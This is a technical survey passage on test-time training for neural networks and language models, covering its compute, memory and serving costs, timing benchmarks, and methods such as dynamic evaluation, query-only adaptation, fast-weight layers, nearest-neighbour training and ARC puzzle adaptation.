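Sun and colleagues give a different formula for the added compute, 2 × batch size × steps. With an illustrative batch of 32 altered copies, ten steps take 640 times as much compute as a frozen model. Replacing them with one larger step, which worked almost as well in preliminary tests, reduces this to 64 times. The two formulas differ because this one counts the copies. With n copies and s steps, the full multiple is 2ns + 1, where the 1 is the final pass and is negligible when n is large. Alet and colleagues' formula is the case n = 1. It suits a conservation law, which the program can check on the query itself. A physical constraint can therefore take far less compute than a loss that needs many altered images.

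Adapting only the last of H equally expensive layers saves much more. The query goes through the whole network once, and each step then repeats only the last layer, forwards and backwards. The cost is

1 + 2s/H

or 1.2 for five steps and 50 layers. Altered copies reduce this saving, because each copy still has to pass through the frozen layers. With 32 copies, ten steps and 50 layers, the cost is about 46 if the program reuses the same copies at every step. It is about 327 if the program makes fresh copies each time, as Sun and colleagues do.

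For a language model, the cost also depends on the length of the answer. Suppose the inner loop takes s steps on a prompt of p tokens and the model then writes a tokens. If every token costs the same, the factor is

1 + 2sp/(p + a)

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and five adaptation steps, adaptation multiplies the total compute by 9.3 for an answer of 200 tokens, but only by 2 for an answer of 9,000. Waiting time usually increases by less, because a processor can handle all the prompt's tokens together but has to generate the answer one token at a time.

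### Measured times

*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) timed several methods on batches of 64 images, using a 50-layer network on an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics processor. AdaBN only recalculates the averages in the normalisation layers. The methods below it in the table also take gradient steps. Times are in milliseconds per batch.

| Method | Until the answer | Updating after the answer | Total |
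|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 38.7 | 0 | 38.7 |
| AdaBN | 41.0 | 0 | 41.1 |
| Tent | 41.1 | 56.1 | 97.1 |
| ETA | 41.1 | 56.6 | 97.7 |
| SHOT-IM | 41.1 | 79.8 | 121.0 |
| CMF | 41.1 | 119.0 | 160.1 |
| SAR | 41.1 | 154.1 | 195.2 |

All these methods carry their weights over from batch to batch, so they can answer first and update afterwards. The user gets the first answer almost as quickly as from a frozen model, but the next batch has to wait for the update to finish. Tailoring can't postpone its update, because it must adapt the weights to the current query before answering it.

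Tent's update took about 1.4 times as long as its forward pass, so assuming the two are equal slightly underestimates the total time. At that ratio, predicting with five steps of tailoring takes 13 times as long as with a frozen model, rather than 11. Adapting every weight can take longer still, because the backward pass then computes one gradient for each layer's inputs and another for its weights. That is about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, which raises the factor for five steps to 16.

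Processing altered copies can take less time than you would expect from the count, because a graphics processor with spare capacity can handle them in parallel. A busy server has little spare capacity, so the count is a better guide to processing time there.

### Skipping easy queries

One way to reduce the average cost is to adapt only when the auxiliary loss is high. In Sun and colleagues' models, about 80% of test images fell below a threshold on the rotation loss, and the other 20% included most of the images that the model got wrong. If the hard images cost 640 and the easy ones cost 1, the average is

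0.2 × 640 + 0.8 × 1 = 128.8

or about 129. This leaves out the cost of checking the loss. Running all 32 copies through the network for the check adds 32 forward passes for each easy image, which raises the average to about 154. For the hard images, the same passes can serve as the start of the first step.

The check makes up a larger share of the compute when adaptation is brief. With a single step, the average is 13.6 without the check and 39.2 with it, so the check takes more compute than everything else combined. Checking only one or two copies would take less compute but be noisier. Sun and colleagues describe both the threshold and the single step as ideas they hadn't thoroughly verified. The share of easy images may also shrink under a severe distribution shift, when the rotation task becomes harder. Skipping adaptation on easy images lowers only the average compute, so a hard image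 takes as long as before, which matters if every answer has a deadline.

Meta-tailoring can also save computation, because its starting weights can improve predictions without any inner steps, as they did for the planets. Prediction then takes the same amount of computation as with any frozen model.

### Memory

The backward pass needs the values that each layer produced during the forward pass, called *activations*, to compute the gradient. A frozen model can discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them, but a model that is about to adapt has to keep them.

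Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, measured how much memory adaptation takes. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, answered six questions about passages of roughly 4,000 characters. After each answer, the program took one gradient step on it, updating only a LoRA adapter with 1.09 million weights. With 64-token answers, peak memory rose from 3.04 to 16.06 GiB. The adapter, its gradient and the two running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight take up only about 17 MB, so activations account for nearly all of the increase, and using a small adapter does little to reduce the memory needed during a step.

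With answers of 16 tokens, peak memory was 7.89 GiB, so each further token added about 0.17 GiB. This is high, probably because the program generated the answer token by token and kept the activations from every stage. An inner loop that trains on a prompt can process the whole text in one pass and should need less memory.

A program can also save memory by discarding the activations and repeating the forward pass later. Derehag timed both approaches on the six questions. Keeping the activations took 77 seconds. The other approach took 114 seconds. It sent the text to a second processor, which repeated the forward pass, updated the adapter and sent it back. Serving the answers without an update took 30 seconds, so even the faster approach took 2.6 times as long.

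Optimiser memory becomes important when all the weights change. At Derehag's precision, gradients and running averages for 1.5 billion weights would need about 18 GB. Sun and colleagues used plain gradient descent without momentum, which keeps no running averages and so needs only a third of this memory.

### Serving many users at once

Like CNGrad's scales and shifts, other small adapters let a server process many users' requests in one batch. Existing systems do this for LoRA adapters, and *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) extended the approach to other types, including (IA)³, which multiplies activations by learned scales much as CNGrad does. Serving a mixture of adapter types took 5% to 17% longer than serving the same number of LoRA adapters. For (IA)³ and a similarly compact type, the server handled at least 1.5 times as many requests as it did after converting those adapters to LoRA.

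These systems assume that an adapter stays fixed while the model writes its answer. Some test-time training methods keep updating the weights during the answer, so one request may need an update while another is only using its weights. *RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) labels each request's next operation as a read, which uses the weights, or a write, which updates them. The server groups reads together and writes together, briefly delaying some requests to make larger groups, and returns each update only to the request it belongs to. The table shows the speed for eight simultaneous requests to a model with 4 billion weights, on one graphics processor.

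| Way of serving | Tokens per second, all requests together |
|---|---|
| One request at a time | 29.5 |
| Three separate copies of the model | 79.8 |
| Grouped reads and writes | 274.6 |
| Grouped, with every request updating constantly | 174.7 |

The gain of up to nine times is relative to a server that handles requests that need adaptation one at a time. It doesn't show that adaptation adds almost no time, and the timing excludes prompt processing.

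Updates can also run on separate processors while the model keeps working. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), 16 language-model agents work on household tasks in a text-based game, each with its own LoRA adapter. The server swaps in each newly trained version of an adapter in under 100 milliseconds. Completing 140 episodes took 14.6 minutes without adaptation, 28.3 minutes with this system, and 186 minutes when adaptation and play took turns. The system increased the time 1.9-fold, but it increased total computation by more than that because it used extra processors for training.

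### When the input doesn't wait

Most tests wait for a method to finish with one input before presenting the next, but a camera keeps recording while the model adapts. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) simulates a stream that delivers images as fast as the frozen model can classify them. A method that runs k times slower than the stream adapts to only one batch in k, and the most recently updated model classifies the rest.

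Tent was about 3 times slower than the stream, and MEMO was 54 times slower. DDA, which uses an image generator to clean up each query, was 810 times slower. The table gives error rates on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Method | No time limit | Constant stream |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| AdaBN | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
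| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |

SAR, from 2023, beat SHOT, from 2020, when there was no time limit, but lost to it by more than four points on the stream. MEMO and DDA adapted to so few images that they hardly improved on the frozen model. EATA did best in both settings. Like SAR, it skips unhelpful images, but it identifies them from the forward pass and so avoids running a backward pass on them. SAR needs gradients to decide which images to reject, so it has to run a backward pass first, and skipping saves it less time.

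Missing some batches can help. When Alfarra and colleagues joined the corruptions into one long stream, Tent and SHOT did better with the time limit than without it, probably because they made fewer updates and so overfit the early corruptions less.

The test assumes that a second copy of the model can classify the missed batches at no cost. Sreeram and colleagues object that small devices often can't run two models at once. In their stricter version, images that arrive while the only model is busy may get no answer, which counts as an error. If the frozen model has accuracy a₀ and an adapting model answers a share α of the batches, adaptation pays only if its accuracy on those batches is above

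a₀/α

When images arrived as fast as the frozen model could process them, ETA made predictions for 41% of the batches. It got 45.6% of those images right, or 18.7% of the whole stream. The frozen model got 18.2% of the stream right, and AdaBN got 30.8%. SAR made predictions for so few batches that it would have scored below AdaBN even if every prediction had been correct.

They also tested interactive use, where late answers lose value, and a fixed total budget for adaptation. CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions without a time limit, but it lost 211 of 240 timed comparisons. Spare capacity makes a large difference. When images arrived at a quarter of the frozen model's maximum speed, the ranking by score was almost the same as without a time limit (correlation 0.97). At full speed, the two rankings were slightly negatively correlated.

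With a one-second limit, most gradient methods adapted to about 20 batches or fewer, and when the program then froze their weights, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to averages in the normalisation layers that hadn't settled. SHOT-IM, which keeps the averages from training, stayed at 32.2%. Anyone planning to stop adaptation early should therefore test accuracy after the weights are frozen as well as during adaptation.

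### Learning when to adapt

A threshold determines only whether the model adapts. When a language model receives many kinds of question, the adaptation method must also be chosen, and an earlier adaptation may already be good enough. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) trains a controller to make these choices. The controller is the language model with an extra LoRA adapter. For each query, it can store material for later training, run one of five adaptation methods, load an adapter from an earlier run, or answer. It can take up to six actions and adapt at most once.

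Training begins with examples of action sequences that had worked in earlier tests. Reinforcement learning then rewards the controller by

R = (U − U_frozen) − λ(C − C_frozen)

where U is the score of the answer and C the computation used, with a small further penalty for invalid actions. A larger λ makes computation more expensive.

On 176 test queries covering mathematics, programming, puzzles, medicine and questions about documents, the frozen Qwen2.5-7B model scored 25.6% and the controller raised this to 51.0%. Using the same adaptation method for every query gave between 24.8% and 33.5%, depending on the method. Over three training runs, the controller corrected 141 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. It reused an earlier adapter for 100 queries, which helped on 61 and did harm on one. Reuse also saves computation. If ten queries share an adapter, the computation for adaptation falls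 to a tenth per query.

When Lu and Kankanhalli raised λ from 0 to 0.4, the controller answered directly 39.8% of the time, up from 11.8%, and computation for adaptation fell by 35.5%. The controller mainly cut back on the method that uses the most computation, which trains on the majority answers to a group of related questions. Moderate values of λ reduced computation by about 30% and produced slightly better answers than λ = 0, so some of the adaptation at λ = 0 had been wasted or harmful.

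The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of queries. Lu and Kankanhalli chose queries so that adaptation could help on about 65% of them. On the full MATH-500 set, one of their methods gave a large benefit on only 7% of the problems. If corrections fell in the same proportion, the controller would correct about 3% of answers instead of 27%. In the test it also turned 1.3% of answers from right to wrong, and that share might not fall, so much of the benefit could disappear. The gain depends little on the document questions, which put the frozen model at a disadvantage because it had to answer them without seeing the document. On the other 141 queries, the gain is still about 25 points.

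The controller also made mistakes with other models. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score by 13.6 points but lowered its mathematics score by 10.5. It also lowered GLM-4-9B's score on questions about long books by 20 points, a drop of two questions out of ten. A controller trained for one model therefore needs retesting, and probably retraining, before use with another.

### Comparing adaptation with a larger frozen model

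The same computation might be better used to run a larger frozen model. For ordinary networks of similar design, the computation in a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of weights. If adaptation multiplies the computation per prediction by F, an adapted model with P weights should therefore be compared with a frozen model of about F × P weights. For a model with 1 billion weights that takes five steps on a single copy, the comparable frozen model has 11 billion weights, or 1.2 billion if the steps adapt only the last of 50 layers.

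Memory can lead to a different comparison. Derehag's peak of 16 GiB is enough to hold a frozen model with about 8 billion weights at the same precision, more than five times as many as the model that used it. A fair comparison has to respect whichever limit applies in practice:

1. Set a budget for processor time and memory per query, on the hardware and with the number of simultaneous users expected in service.
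2. Time the whole adapted system, including altered copies, checks, updates and the final pass. Record the slowest queries as well as the average.
3. Find the best frozen systems that fit the same budget. Besides a larger model, try the same small model with its predictions averaged over altered copies. Averaging n copies takes n forward passes, compared with 2n + 1 passes for a single adaptation step on them.
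4. Give every system the same labelled data for training and tuning.
5. Repeat the comparison at several budgets, because the order may change.
6. Add the cost of training, divided by the number of queries the system will probably answer.

A language model with frozen weights can also spend the same compute on longer reasoning. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) converts training steps into reasoning tokens for a method that updates only part of the attention layers and reuses the stored prompt. The equivalent number of reasoning tokens is about twice the number of steps times the number of tokens in each step, so eight steps on 512 tokens each take as much compute as about 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

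The last step in the list can reverse the result. Suppose the larger model takes 10,000 more processor-hours to train. Over 10 million queries, that adds 3.6 seconds of processor time to each, which may be more than the inner loop takes. Over 10 billion queries, it adds less than 4 milliseconds. Adaptation is therefore easiest to justify for a specialised model with few users, or on a device that can't hold a larger model.

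## Adapting language models to a prompt

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. Any prompt offers the same exercise, since every token in it is the right answer to a prediction the model could have made one step earlier. For a prompt with tokens x_1, …, x_T, the auxiliary loss is

L_aux = −(1/(T − 1)) Σ ln p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore contains 999 labelled examples, and the designer doesn't need a substitute task such as predicting rotations. But a model that gets better at predicting the wording of a contract may not get better at finding the clause that settles a question about it. For training on the prompt to improve the answer, the gradient of the loss on the prompt still has to align with the gradient of the loss on the answer. Xu and colleagues, who learned a separate step size for each layer, found that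 a second fixed-size step on the prompt ruined a Llama model's answers.

### Dynamic evaluation

*Dynamic evaluation* is the oldest method of this kind for neural networks. Tomáš Mikolov and others proposed it in 2010, and Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, refined it and tested it thoroughly. The method cuts a long text into short segments, of five words or 20 characters in their tests. It predicts the first segment with the starting weights, takes a gradient step on that segment's loss, predicts the second segment with the new weights, and continues in this way to the end. The model always predicts a segment before training on it, so the test is fair. In simplified form, the update after segment s_i is

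θ_i = θ_{i−1} − η ∇L(s_i) / (√M + ε) + λ(θ_0 − θ_{i−1})

M is the average squared gradient of each weight over the training data, so a weight whose gradients are usually large gets smaller updates. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values θ_0, so the influence of older segments fades. With λ = 0.01, for example, an update would lose half its effect over 69 segments.

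Krause and colleagues measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely words. On newspaper articles, Mikolov's version cut a standard recurrent network's perplexity from 85.6 to 76.2, and the refinements cut it to 71.7. On WikiText-2, which keeps related Wikipedia articles in order, a stronger network improved from 66.1 to 44.3. Much of this gain probably comes from repetition, since a word that occurs once in a document is likely to occur again. A simple cache, which raises the probability of words that followed similar passages earlier in the text, cut the perplexity of nearly the same network from 65.8 to 52.0 without changing any weights.

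Adapting a small number of weights can give most of the benefit of adapting the whole network. When a model predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, adapting all 46 million weights lowered the error from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character. Adapting only an added matrix of 250,000 weights, which starts at zero, lowered it to 1.13.

Those recurrent networks compressed all earlier text into a state of fixed size. A transformer can access earlier tokens through its attention layers, so less information needs to be stored in its weights. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause et al., 2019) applied the method to transformers, using texts with dependencies that span sentences and paragraphs.

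### What the methods train on

Later methods differ mainly in the material they use for the inner loop. Only some of them are self-supervised on the query alone.

| Training material | What counts as the right answer | Self-supervised on the query alone? |
|---|---|---|
| the prompt's own text | the next token, or the model's features for it | yes, though some methods need special training beforehand |
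| similar texts from a database | the next token in those texts | no, it needs the database |
| worked examples in the prompt | the answers that the user supplied | no, it needs labels |
| the model's own attempts at an answer | agreement with the majority of attempts | it needs no labels, but usually a group of related queries |

The last row describes test-time reinforcement learning.

The best material to train on depends on the task. SEAL trains a model on a document supplied with the question. When Lu and Kankanhalli used it for every query, accuracy rose by 43 points on questions about passages that the frozen model couldn't see, but fell by 37 points on mathematics.

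### Why attention weakens in long prompts

Models with room for hundreds of thousands of tokens still overlook a line of code or a clause in the middle of a prompt. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* traces part of the problem to the arithmetic of attention. For each token, an attention layer multiplies the token's features by three matrices to get a search vector q, a key k and a value v. The score of an earlier token j is q·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. The layer converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values. (The usual name for q is the query vector, which is different from the query that the user sends.)

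Suppose that one relevant token scores Δ higher than each of m irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is then

1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ))

With a margin of Δ = 5, the relevant token gets 60% of the attention among 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. To keep the share at 60%, the margin would have to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6. The required margin therefore grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, while a frozen model's margin may not grow. The paper calls this *score dilution*.

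It also argues that writing out longer reasoning can't fix the problem, because each new token uses the same weights and can pick up the relevant value only in proportion to the attention it gives that value. This argument covers only one attention layer. A reasoning token that states what to look for changes the search vectors of later tokens without changing any weights, so the theory leaves open whether reasoning helps in a full model.

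### Updating only the search vectors

Adapting all the weights to a long prompt would be very slow, because any change to them alters the keys and values of every token, and the model then has to read the whole prompt again. By the paper's estimate, one such step on 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as writing about 120,000. Query-only test-time training avoids this by changing only the matrices that produce the search vectors:

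1. Read the whole prompt once and store its keys and values.
2. Pick a random span of 128 tokens and compute the loss on predicting each next token, using the stored keys and values.
3. Take a gradient step on the search matrices in every layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 32 steps, then write the answer.

If the loss were −ln α, where α is the attention share of the relevant token, its gradient with respect to q would be (μ − k*)/√d. Here k* is the relevant token's key and μ is the attention-weighted average of all the keys. A gradient step would therefore move q towards the relevant key and away from the average, and would help most where attention is most diffuse.

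This derivation uses a loss that already identifies the relevant token. The actual loss is next-token prediction on random spans, most of which have little to do with the question. Training on these spans may improve the model's search within the document in general, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

The paper tested both ways of using computation on two artificial tasks: finding an error in a log of bank transfers and finding a bug in a code repository. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, with accuracy in percent. "Share" is the average attention on the relevant tokens.

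| Task | Prompt length (tokens) | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: share | Query-only: accuracy | Query-only: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 36.0 | 0.46 | 28.0 | 0.42 |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 6.0 | 0.22 | 14.4 | 0.41 |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 8.4 | 0.25 |
| Code | 512 | 50.0 | 0.64 | 45.7 | 0.58 |
| Code | 2,050 | 21.6 | 0.38 | 41.6 | 0.51 |
| Code | 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.12 | 20.2 | 0.35 |

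Reasoning worked better for the shortest prompts, and adaptation worked better for the longer ones. As the theory predicts, attention on the relevant tokens fell as prompts grew, and adaptation slowed the fall. But diluted attention can't be the whole problem, because the adapted model's accuracy halved between 512 and 2,536 tokens of bank log, while the share of its attention on the relevant tokens hardly changed.

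On two collections of realistic tasks, the average scores were as follows.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Query-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | LongBench-v2 | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | LongBench-v2 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | LongBench-v2 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ZeroScrolls | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | ZeroScrolls | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
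| Qwen3-8B | ZeroScrolls | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 12.6 and 14.1 points for Qwen3-4B are relative to a plain prompt. Compared with reasoning, the gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points. They shrink to about 3 and 4 points against a stronger baseline that splits the reasoning budget into eight shorter attempts and takes the majority answer. Adaptation helped most with finding and combining facts. On two of the summarising tasks, it did no better than a plain prompt, except that the smallest of the three models improved on one of them.

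In this comparison, the method used the best learning rate for each dataset, chosen on held-out examples, while reasoning got no similar tuning. Computation was also matched inconsistently. The accuracy tests allowed 8,192 reasoning tokens, but the timing tests equated the same 32 steps of adaptation with between 77 and 1,434 tokens, depending on the model and prompt length. If the timing figures are right, reasoning did worse despite being allowed much more computation. Adaptation adds little time when the prompt is very long. With 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B took 234 seconds without adaptation and 247 with it.

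The gains haven't carried over well to other models and tests. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) ran the method with the same 32 steps on four base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. On RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks that require finding information in long prompts, three models gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points and Mistral-7B lost 4.7. This suggests that the method needs tuning for each model. It doesn't refute the original results, because the paper used one learning rate throughout and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

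### A memory made of weights

The methods so far adapt an ordinary model, but another line of research builds the inner loop into the model's design. In a *TTT layer*, which Yu Sun and others introduced in 2024, a small model inside the network serves as its memory. The network updates this small model by gradient descent as it reads and uses it to process later tokens. Researchers call weights that change during reading *fast weights*.

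In the simplest case the memory is a matrix W. Each token produces a key k and a value v, and the inner loss is ½‖Wk − v‖², which is low when the memory returns the right value for the key. One gradient step gives

W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

In a small example, the memory W is a 2 × 2 matrix that starts at zero, and the step size η is 0.5. A token arrives with k = (1, 0) and v = (2, 1). The memory returns (0, 0) for this key, so the error is (2, 1), and the step changes the first column of W to (1, 0.5). If the same key comes up again, the memory returns (1, 0.5), halfway to the right value. Writing the same pair a second time brings the output to (1.5, 0.75). A token with the key (0, 1) changes only the second column and leaves this association intact, but a key between the two would partly overwrite it.

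Leaving out the term Wk gives the simpler rule W ← W + ηvkᵀ. A processor can compute these writes in parallel, because none depends on what W already contains. But the writes no longer correct errors in the memory. In the example, writing the same pair four times would make the memory return (4, 2), twice the right value.

The memory stays the same size however long the text is, whereas the store of keys and values in an attention layer grows with every token. But a small memory must lose or blur some of the text.

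TTT-E2E, an architecture by Tandon and colleagues, uses the whole network's next-token loss instead of a separate loss for each memory layer. This makes it close to dynamic evaluation with meta-trained starting weights.

These architectures keep much of the original idea. The weights change during prediction, the loss needs no labels beyond the text itself, and the model returns to its starting weights for the next text. But the inner loop has a different purpose. Sun and colleagues (2020) used it to repair a working classifier when its inputs changed, and the classifier could also run without it. In a TTT layer, the inner loop serves as the network's memory, so the network needs it even for familiar text. The outer loop also learns what to use as keys and values, so the designer doesn't choose a property that each prediction should satisfy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training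 for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) calls the two meanings of test-time training "related but distinct".

### Adding a memory to an existing model

Training a new architecture from scratch is expensive, so Ouyang and colleagues' method, TTT-NTP, adds fast weights to existing transformers. It uses as its memory the last matrix W in a layer's fully connected block, which turns the activations z_t for token t into the block's output. The key is z_t, and the value is a learned projection of h_{t+1}, the features that enter the same block at the next token. Those features reflect the next token and everything before it, so each write moves the block towards what the model is about to compute.

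The model first needs further pre-training, on between 0.1 and 2 billion tokens. During this phase, the simpler write rule stores each chunk of text, and only later chunks can use what it stored. At prediction time, the program reads the prompt once and finds the best change ΔW for all its tokens together (or the last 8,192, if the prompt is longer):

minimise over ΔW: ‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The columns of X are the keys and the columns of Y are the values. The second term keeps the change small. This problem has an exact solution, so the inner loop needs no gradient steps:

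ΔW = (Y − WX)Xᵀ (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The program adds a multiple of ΔW to W, writes the answer, and then restores W. The first part of the formula, (Y − WX)Xᵀ, is the direction of an ordinary gradient step. The inverse matrix stops keys that recur often from dominating the result. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on RULER was 12.6, compared with 55.8 for the frozen model.

The table gives RULER scores averaged over prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The third column shows the effect of the extra pre-training without fast weights.

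| Model | Released model | Extra pre-training only | *In-Place Test-Time Training* | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

TTT-NTP improved all four models, by 2.9 to 4.1 points, while the extra pre-training made three of them worse. *In-Place Test-Time Training* uses the same data and updates the same matrices as TTT-NTP, but its targets blend the features of several neighbouring tokens. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B with everything else equal, using the next token's features alone beat three such blends by about five points or more at every prompt length. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal, but it is less clear how much the update at prediction time contributes, because the comparison does not include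 the same trained model with that update switched off.

The gains were largest for long prompts, reaching 11.7 points for Qwen3-4B at 16,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the same model lost 3.5 points. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, average scores changed by less than a point.

The evidence from real documents is weaker. On 215 multiple-choice questions from LongBench-v2, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 31.2% and Mistral's from 26.5% to 30.2%. Both released models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama gained 12 questions and Mistral gained 8, but the extra pre-training alone gave Llama 8 of its 12.

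### Training on similar texts

A short prompt may contain too little text to learn from. Hardt and Sun (2023) retrieve more text from the Pile, a public collection of books, code, web pages and other text, in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. They turned each of the Pile's 210 million training sequences into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together. For each query, the system finds the 50 nearest texts, takes one gradient step on each (or on each chunk of a long text), predicts, and restores the starting weights. This is Bottou and Vapnik's local learning on a very large scale, except that the model starts from its pre-trained weights.

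Hardt and Sun trained on the nearest text first. The reverse order did significantly worse, although one might expect it to work better because the model would see the most relevant text last. They suggest that the first step, which tends to be the largest, should use the best example.

The table gives results for GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. For dynamic evaluation, the model trained on the first half of each text and predicted the second.

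| Text | Frozen | Neighbours placed in the prompt | Dynamic evaluation | Training on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| Program code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.51 |
| Company emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The largest gains came on kinds of text, such as code, that GPT-2 had seen little of in training. GPT-Neo, which had trained on the whole Pile, gained less, so part of the benefit comes from supplying pre-training the model had missed. The comparison with putting neighbours in the prompt is weak, because GPT-2 Large could take in only about 1,000 tokens at a time, so most of the neighbours didn't fit, and it had no practice with prompts built this way. Current models can take in far more text, and the result may not hold for them.

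The system also risked leakage because it searched for neighbours using the same text it then had to predict. Hardt and Sun checked this with a smaller GPT-2 by searching with the first half of each text and predicting the second. The error fell to 83% of the frozen model's, compared with 82% with the original search, so leakage explains very little of the gain.

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with 20 neighbours. The smallest GPT-2's error on code fell to 51% of its original value, and its error on proceedings of the European Parliament fell to 68%. The method also helped a newer reasoning model, with 1.5 billion weights, on mathematical text. But that model took 130 seconds per text, and the smallest GPT-2, on a slower processor, took about 12 minutes for a book.

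### Choosing texts that don't repeat each other

The texts nearest to a prompt are often near-copies of one another. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for Michael Jordan's age and number of children. The two nearest sentences in a small database give his age and his date of birth, but not how many children he has.

Their method, SIFT, picks texts one at a time so as to leave as little uncertainty as possible about the response. It measures the similarity k(x, x′) of two texts by the inner product of their feature vectors. After choosing a set X of texts, the remaining uncertainty about the prompt x* is

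σ² = k(x*, x*) − k_Xᵀ (K_X + λI)⁻¹ k_X

The vector k_X contains the similarity of each chosen text to the prompt, and the matrix K_X contains the similarities between the chosen texts. The inverse of K_X discounts information that those texts repeat.

As an invented example, suppose the prompt is the vector (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate stands for age and the second for children. The database has two copies of a sentence about age, (1, 0), and one sentence about children, (0, 1). With λ = 0.1, the uncertainty starts at 1, and choosing a sentence about age reduces it to 0.42. Nearest-neighbour search would then choose the other copy, because its similarity to the prompt is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the sentence about children, but this would only reduce the uncertainty to 0.39. SIFT chooses the sentence about children because it reduces the uncertainty to 0.09.

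If λ were above about 2.6, SIFT would choose the copy too. This makes sense because a large λ corresponds to a small learning rate. The model doesn't fully learn a sentence from one small step, so a second step on the same sentence still helps.

Hübotter and colleagues prove that SIFT's uncertainty falls towards the lowest level the database allows, and that the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n texts. Nearest-neighbour search has no such guarantee, since every text after the first may be redundant. The proof treats the model as linear in fixed features, a reasonable approximation for a few small training steps. In tests on the Pile, SIFT consistently beat nearest-neighbour search and took little extra time. Its uncertainty estimate also predicted how much adaptation would help, so a program can use it to decide when to stop.

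### Practice puzzles made from worked examples

Sometimes the prompt contains solved examples. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle includes two to seven solved pairs of grids, and the model must produce the output for a new input grid. The rules are meant to be unfamiliar, so a model can't rely on having seen them in training.

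Akyürek and colleagues turn the solved pairs into practice puzzles by leaving out each pair in turn. With three pairs, for example, one practice puzzle shows the model pairs 1 and 2, and the model must predict the output of pair 3. Reordering the pairs, flipping or rotating the grids and swapping colours produce more puzzles, up to a limit of 250. The program trains a new LoRA adapter on them and uses it only for that puzzle. To answer, the model solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle. The program then turns the results back to the original orientation and uses a vote to pick the two answers that the rules allow.

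The user supplied the answers to the examples, so the inner loop has true labels and directly lowers the main-task loss on examples that follow the same rule as the query. It can overfit to so few pairs, and the transformations help prevent this.

The researchers first fine-tuned their models on artificial puzzles of the same kind. On 80 test puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights then solved about six times as many with adaptation as with its weights frozen. Leaving out parts of the method had the following effects.

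| Change to the method | Fewer puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| no flips, rotations or colour swaps | 55% |
| training on single pairs, without other pairs shown as examples | 38% |
| one adapter shared by all puzzles | 24% |
| loss on the left-out answer only, ignoring the answers shown before it | about 10% |

The second row suggests that adaptation mostly improves the model's use of examples in its prompt. Training on isolated pairs teaches the model the rule but gives it no practice in inferring the rule from examples, which is what it does when it answers.

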